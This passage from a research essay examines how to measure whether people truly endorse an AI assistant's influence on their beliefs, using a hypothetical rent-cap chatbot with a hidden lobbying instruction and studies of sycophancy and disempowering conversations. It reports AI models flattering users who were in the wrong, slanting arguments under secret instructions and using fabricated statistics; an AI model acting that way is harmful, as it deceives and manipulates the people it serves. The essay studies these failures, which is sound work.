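Even a well-chosen limit doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. It would stop an honest assistant from changing someone's mind by 40 points with excellent evidence, but allow a dishonest one to change it by 3 points with a lie. *Constructive Alignment* partly addresses this by also forbidding the AI to increase the expected error in factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That condition would rule out the lie but, like the accuracy test, would not rule out the recruiter case.

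The framework also leaves open the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits, which it describes as partly moral choices. A baseline of no intervention protects people from manipulation, but it can be a poor guide when their preferences were already moving towards addiction or violence.

### Standards the influence did not touch

The remaining option is to ask the influenced person to judge the influence only by standards that she already held and that the influence didn't change. In the rent-cap case, researchers could describe to the user several secret attempts at influence unrelated to housing, such as a drug company giving hidden instructions to a health chatbot. Before and after the conversation, she would rate how acceptable each attempt was. A control group that talked about something else would do the same.

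If her ratings changed no more than the control group's did on average, the conversation probably didn't change her general view of secret influence, and her verdict on the housing company would deserve more weight. If people who talked to the slanted assistant became 15 points more tolerant of secrecy and the control group didn't change, their approval of the company would be suspect.

She could keep her general standards but make an exception for a cause she now supports. To check for this, researchers could again vary the cause, asking some users about the housing company's instruction and others about an identical one from a tenants' union. If users become more lenient towards the company after the conversation and harsher towards the union, their changed opinion of the cap is affecting their judgment of the method.

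Asking people to judge an influence by standards it hasn't changed works best when they are judging the method of influence, because they often have settled views about methods that a single conversation doesn't affect. It is less useful for judging the new belief or preference. The user can say that a recruiter shouldn't conceal his instructions, but no general rule about secrecy will settle whether she should care less about living near her parents. Influence can also spread beyond its topic. When an AI argued people out of one conspiracy theory, their belief in others fell slightly too, so researchers have to check that the standard itself hasn't changed. And some good influences are supposed to change a person's standards. A course on how to evaluate evidence would fail if students could judge it only by the standards they had when they enrolled.

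Outsiders can apply standards that the user's conversation didn't change, but they may have talked to the same assistant themselves. If half the city has used the housing website, a panel of residents will include many people the company has already influenced. Their agreement with the user would look like independent support even though the same influence partly caused it. An AI assessor built on the same model as the assistant may have a similar problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* warns of a wider version of this problem, in which people's reasoning comes to align with AI-generated perspectives and their views become less diverse.

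Researchers could ask potential assessors which assistants they use and recruit people who have never used the one under test. That gets harder as an assistant becomes popular, and the people who still avoid it may be unusually suspicious of AI. Researchers would do better to collect some judgments before a product is released, from people who have read a description of its methods and sample transcripts. Later panels could judge the same material. If later panels were much more tolerant than the first, researchers would still have to find out whether people had learned something about the assistant or had only got used to it.

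## How far the measures agree

An AI's influence on a user can also shape how she judges that influence, and how her neighbours judge it if they use the same assistant. Because any one proxy for endorsement can fail, researchers could check several against one another. Two proxies that both track endorsement should usually give similar results for the same person, and the degree to which they do is called their convergent validity.

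Agreement between measures is, on its own, weak evidence that they measure endorsement. Users' ratings after a debriefing might match their ratings a month later only because both reflect how much they liked the assistant. A good measure of endorsement therefore also needs discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't correlate too closely with measures of other things, such as satisfaction.

### Checking both at once

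In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both kinds of validity. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

In this invented example, the traits are endorsement and satisfaction. The user rates both after a debriefing and again a month later, and an outsider who has read the transcript estimates her answers.

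| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Endorsement, after debriefing | (0.70) | | | | | |
| B. Satisfaction, after debriefing | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | |
| C. Endorsement, a month later | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.70) | | | |
| D. Satisfaction, a month later | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| E. Endorsement, outsider's estimate | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.30) | |
| F. Satisfaction, outsider's estimate | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.40) |

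The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning how well each measure would correlate with a repeat of itself. The three measures of endorsement correlate at 0.50 (A with C), 0.25 (A with E) and 0.20 (C with E). All three correlations are positive, so the measures agree somewhat.

The problem in column A is that users' endorsement after the debriefing correlates less with their endorsement a month later (0.50) than with their satisfaction on the same day (0.60). Either the post-debrief rating partly measures how much they enjoyed the conversation, or their mood that day affected both answers. A researcher who had collected only the two endorsement ratings would have considered 0.50 a good result.

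### How noise limits agreement

The outsiders in the example seem to do badly, but a noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The outsider's estimate of endorsement has a reliability of 0.3, and the post-debrief rating has a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be no higher than about 0.46, the square root of 0.3 × 0.7. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.25 by this maximum gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.55, which is reasonably strong.

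Averaging the estimates of ten outsiders would raise their reliability to about 0.81 and the cap to about 0.75. The same true correlation would then produce an observed correlation of about 0.41.

The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities used in it are accurate. If the outsiders' reliability were really 0.2, the estimated true correlation would be 0.67. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. That is reasonable when one measure comes from the user and the other from a stranger, but not when both come from a user whose bad mood affects both answers.

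### Approval of conversations that an AI judge flagged

The most extensive evidence of conflict in real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the AI's, or lead her to hand over decisions that should reflect her values. A small model removed those with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of these effects.

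Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

The evidence about approval comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the thumbs-up rate among flagged conversations with the rate among all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred.

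| What the AI judge found | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher for each |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that a value judgment was not the user's own | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Substantially lower |

Model-written summaries of the main sample suggest that in about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or similar claims, and most kept believing them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. A researcher who used regret to find unacceptable influences would therefore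 identify many of the message cases but miss most of the conspiracy cases.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that users see these conversations differently in the moment than they do afterward. The data only partly support this, because they come from different conversations, not from the same users followed over time.

The differences in approval also arise partly because the labels and the users' ratings reflect some of the same feelings. The AI judge used expressions of regret to identify actions that went against a user's values, and a user who has just complained that the AI made her do stupid things is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise.

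The labels are imprecise. In a check on 50 conversations, the judge's grade matched a human's exactly in 74% of 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. An error of one level still matters because the approval comparison depends on the line between "mild" and "moderate", and such an error can put a conversation on the wrong side of it. The researchers checked the actual-harm labels on only a handful of examples. They found no examples of distorted value judgments to check, so that row of the table deserves the least weight.

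Since the judge was given one conversation at a time, it would miss a user who regretted a message three days later and never mentioned it to Claude. Users who click thumbs up or down may also be unrepresentative. Nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply to the same question, although flagged conversations had higher approval across all topics.

A user may also fully endorse a conversation that has been flagged. In an invented example from a related test, a parent asks whether to keep the television off while a toddler screams. Both of the AI's replies advise holding firm, but one is more directive and the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The researchers present the first as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. A parent who wanted a straight answer could reasonably prefer the directive reply. A preference model, which developers train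 to predict which responses people will prefer, also scored that reply higher. But across 360 such prompts, picking the responses this model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter people too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

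The models dated from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It also reported that the rate for relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

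These are the estimated differences between people whose AI agreed with them and people whose AI did not, on 7-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Quality of the advice | Would use the AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
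| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People whose AI agreed with them were less willing to apologize or make amends, but they rated its advice more highly. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of this group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the group whose AI disagreed.

Quality ratings in the live chats differed between the two groups by roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the groups' ratings overlapped heavily. A single good rating is therefore only weak evidence that someone talked to the version that took their side.

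Whether these ratings conflict with an outside judgment depends on the experiment. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had judged the user's behaviour, but not the AI's influence on her. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The disagreeing AI, which was instructed to treat their behaviour as "morally unacceptable", may have pushed them too far the other way.

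No group used a neutral AI, so it is harder to tell how much each version changed people's views. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

The participants gave all their ratings before learning whether the researchers had set their AI to agree or disagree, and the researchers didn't ask them to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change once they can see the sycophancy, as when someone stops trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. A second set of ratings would have tested this and measured endorsement as well as satisfaction.

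### Which pairs researchers have compared

The six proxies for endorsement make 15 pairs, and for most pairs a search found no study that measured both proxies. The table starts with immediate approval, meaning ratings or choices made before any disclosure. Researchers have compared it with other measures more often than any of the six proxies, although it isn't a proxy for endorsement itself.

| Pair | Closest evidence | Result |
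|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval and post-debrief rating | Salvi and colleagues; Smith and colleagues | Approval fell after the debriefing, but most readers who had kept their books still kept them |
| Immediate approval and third-party assessor | *Who's in Charge?*; Cheng and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | Users approved as much or more of conversations that outsiders would criticize |
| Immediate approval and accuracy test | Experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories | Ratings differed only slightly between the two |
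| Post-debrief rating and accuracy test | The same experiments | People gave up misleading changes and kept accurate ones, but an AI had rebutted the false claims first |
| Prior consent and delayed re-evaluation | Gardner and colleagues, on psychiatric patients | 52% of those who first denied needing hospital later said they had needed it |
| Third-party assessor and delayed re-evaluation | Studies of involuntary psychiatric patients | Between 33% and 81% came to see their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial |
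| Accuracy test and delayed re-evaluation | *Who's in Charge?* | Most users who acted on false beliefs showed no regret later in the conversation |
| Post-debrief rating with delayed re-evaluation or third-party assessor (2 pairs) | None found | |
| Prior consent with post-debrief rating, third-party assessor or accuracy test (3 pairs) | None found | |
| Informed counterfactual judgment with any other proxy (5 pairs) | None found | |
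| Third-party assessor and accuracy test | None found | |

Even in the rows that have evidence, the evidence fits only loosely. Gardner's patients gave their first opinion after they had arrived in hospital, so it wasn't really prior consent. *Who's in Charge?* used an AI judge to decide which beliefs were false, so its accuracy test was itself an outside assessment.

Most of this evidence also compares groups, whereas convergent validity is about whether measures agree across individuals. In the sycophancy experiments, the group that was less willing to make amends gave higher ratings. But within that group, the people who gave the highest ratings may have been no less willing to make amends than the rest. Researchers would have to correlate ratings with willingness to make amends among people who talked to the same version of the AI.

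### Why two measures disagree

Noise is the least worrying explanation for disagreement, because researchers can reduce it by repeating the measurement or adding raters. If the gap between users and outsiders closes as they add raters, much of the apparent disagreement was noise.

Averaging doesn't remove bias, and a correlation can fail to show it. If every user's rating is 15 points too high, the correlation with any other measure stays the same. Researchers therefore also have to compare averages, preferably for an influence that nearly everyone would reject, such as a fabricated statistic. A bias that two measures share can even increase the agreement between them.

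Two measures can also disagree because they capture different things, in which case both may be right. In one of the sycophancy experiments, telling participants that a reply came from a person and not an AI raised their rating of its quality by 0.64 points, but made no significant difference to how far it swayed them. A researcher who used the quality ratings to estimate influence would conclude that replies swayed people more when they were told a person wrote them, which the experiment did not find.

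No statistical correction can fix this last problem, so researchers have to ask everyone about the same thing.

### Four verdicts on the rent cap

Suppose researchers collect four verdicts on the rent-cap conversation. Beforehand, the user said she would refuse to talk to an assistant that a company had secretly told to argue for one side. A month after reading the instruction, she says she accepts what happened. Eight out of ten outsiders object to the conversation. Construction falls after the cap passes, as she predicted.

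That is two verdicts in favour and two against. Before trying to settle it, the researchers should ask her separately about the belief, the method and the aim, which might give this:

| Source of the verdict | New belief | Hidden instruction | Company's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user beforehand | No verdict | Refuses | Refuses |
| The user a month later | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Outsiders | No verdict | Object | Object |
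| Accuracy test | True | No verdict | No verdict |

The measures no longer conflict. Her general "yes" was about the belief, which the outcome supports, and everyone who judged the secrecy dislikes it. She rejects the method and the aim, so she doesn't endorse the influence, even though it left her with a true belief.

The case is harder if she now accepts the hidden instruction too. Her earlier and later judgments of it then conflict, and the researchers have to find out why. If she still condemns an identical instruction from a tenants' union, her approval deserves little weight. But she may have learned during the month that every campaign in the city uses such assistants, and decided she minds less than she expected. In that case, her earlier refusal was less informed.

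The outsiders can't break the tie if they gave only their own opinion of secret lobbying and didn't predict hers.

The true belief doesn't undermine it either, because a correct prediction about construction doesn't affect whether she minds who was paying for the argument.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Averaging the measures into a single score can hide disagreement between them. On a 0–100 scale, a person with mixed feelings who scores 50 on all four measures has the same average as a person who scores 90, 80, 20 and 10, a conflict that researchers should investigate. Averaging makes sense when ten outsiders answer the same question, because their differences are largely noise, but it makes much less sense when the measures capture different things.

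They could instead accept an influence only if every measure returns a yes, or reject it only if at least one returns a no. These rules give the same result when every measure returns a yes or a no, but they differ when one returns neither. In the job case, the accuracy test can't determine whether the user should care less about living near her family. The influence can therefore never pass under the first rule, while under the second the result depends only on the other measures.

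Strict rules are powerful when measures make different mistakes. Take three measures that each endorse 90% of acceptable influences and 30% of unacceptable ones, and suppose that half of all influences are acceptable:

| Rule | Acceptable influences that pass | Unacceptable influences that pass | Chance that one that passes is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 90% | 30% | 75% |
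| At least two of three approve | 97% | 22% | 82% |
| All three approve, with unrelated errors | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| All three approve, with identical errors | 90% | 30% | 75% |

The last row is the most worrying, because three ratings from a user whose standards the assistant has changed may be little better than one, even if they agree closely. Adding a measure with a different weakness, such as a judgment she made before the change, is more useful than asking her again.

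Stricter tests also reject more acceptable influences. If all six proxies had to approve an influence, and each independently rejected 10% of acceptable influences by mistake, the test would reject 47% of acceptable influences. Many of those would be changes people would have been glad of, like the pianist's love of music.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios uses more of the information than any of these rules. With the same error rates, an approval multiplies the odds that an influence is acceptable by 3, and a refusal divides them by 7. Two approvals and two refusals therefore lower the probability from 50% to about 16%. This calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated, and it applies only when all four verdicts are about the same thing.

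A sensible compromise is to average a person's repeated answers to the same question, then require that they accept the belief, the method and the aim separately. A company that conceals its instructions couldn't make up for the secrecy by being right about construction. The threshold for each would depend on the stakes. Wrongly rejecting a correction to someone's beliefs about her medication matters more than wrongly rejecting a sales pitch.

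### Taking every measure on the same people

Filling in the empty rows would require one study that collects all six proxies. The main difficulty is that the measures interfere with one another. Asking about prior consent can warn people about the influence, and people who give a rating after the debriefing may feel bound to repeat it a month later.

Two weeks before the conversation, participants would rate a rent-cap proposal in a distant city where none of them can vote, and give probabilities for checkable claims about rent caps. They would also say which of eight kinds of influence they would agree to, one of which would be the hidden instruction. A random third would skip the list, so that researchers could test whether seeing it made the others more wary.

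Each participant would then talk to one of four assistants:

- one that openly summarizes both sides
- one that argues against the cap and says who is paying for it
- one that argues against the cap under a hidden instruction, using only accurate claims
- one that does the same with a fabricated statistic

The first and last of these cases are clear, and a measure that doesn't distinguish between them isn't worth using on the two in between.

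Right after the conversation, participants would rate their satisfaction and give their probabilities again. Everyone would read the instruction and learn about any fabrication the same day. A random half would then rate the belief, the method and the aim, and say whether they would have continued if they had known. The other half would answer those questions for the first time a month later, when the first half answered them again. Comparing the two halves' answers at one month would show whether rating early changes later ratings.

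Ten outsiders with similar starting views would read each transcript and the instruction, but not the user's final ratings. They would estimate her answers to the same questions and her satisfaction, which she would rate again after a month. The researchers could then fill in the matrix above with real data.

The researchers would need roughly 320 completed sets of answers for each assistant, or 1,280 in all, to estimate a correlation of about 0.3 to within 0.1. If a third of participants dropped out, they would have to recruit about 1,900. Because only half would give ratings on the day, correlations that use those ratings would be less precise unless the researchers doubled the sample. The outsiders would be a large part of the cost because their 12,800 readings, at five minutes each, would take over a thousand hours.

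The analysis should calculate correlations for each of the four assistants separately before pooling them. Across all four, almost any two measures will correlate if both give lower scores to the fabricated statistic. Within a single assistant, a correlation shows whether the measures agree about which people accept the same treatment. The group with the hidden instruction and accurate claims is the most interesting because reasonable people will differ about it, and a measure of endorsement has to detect those differences.
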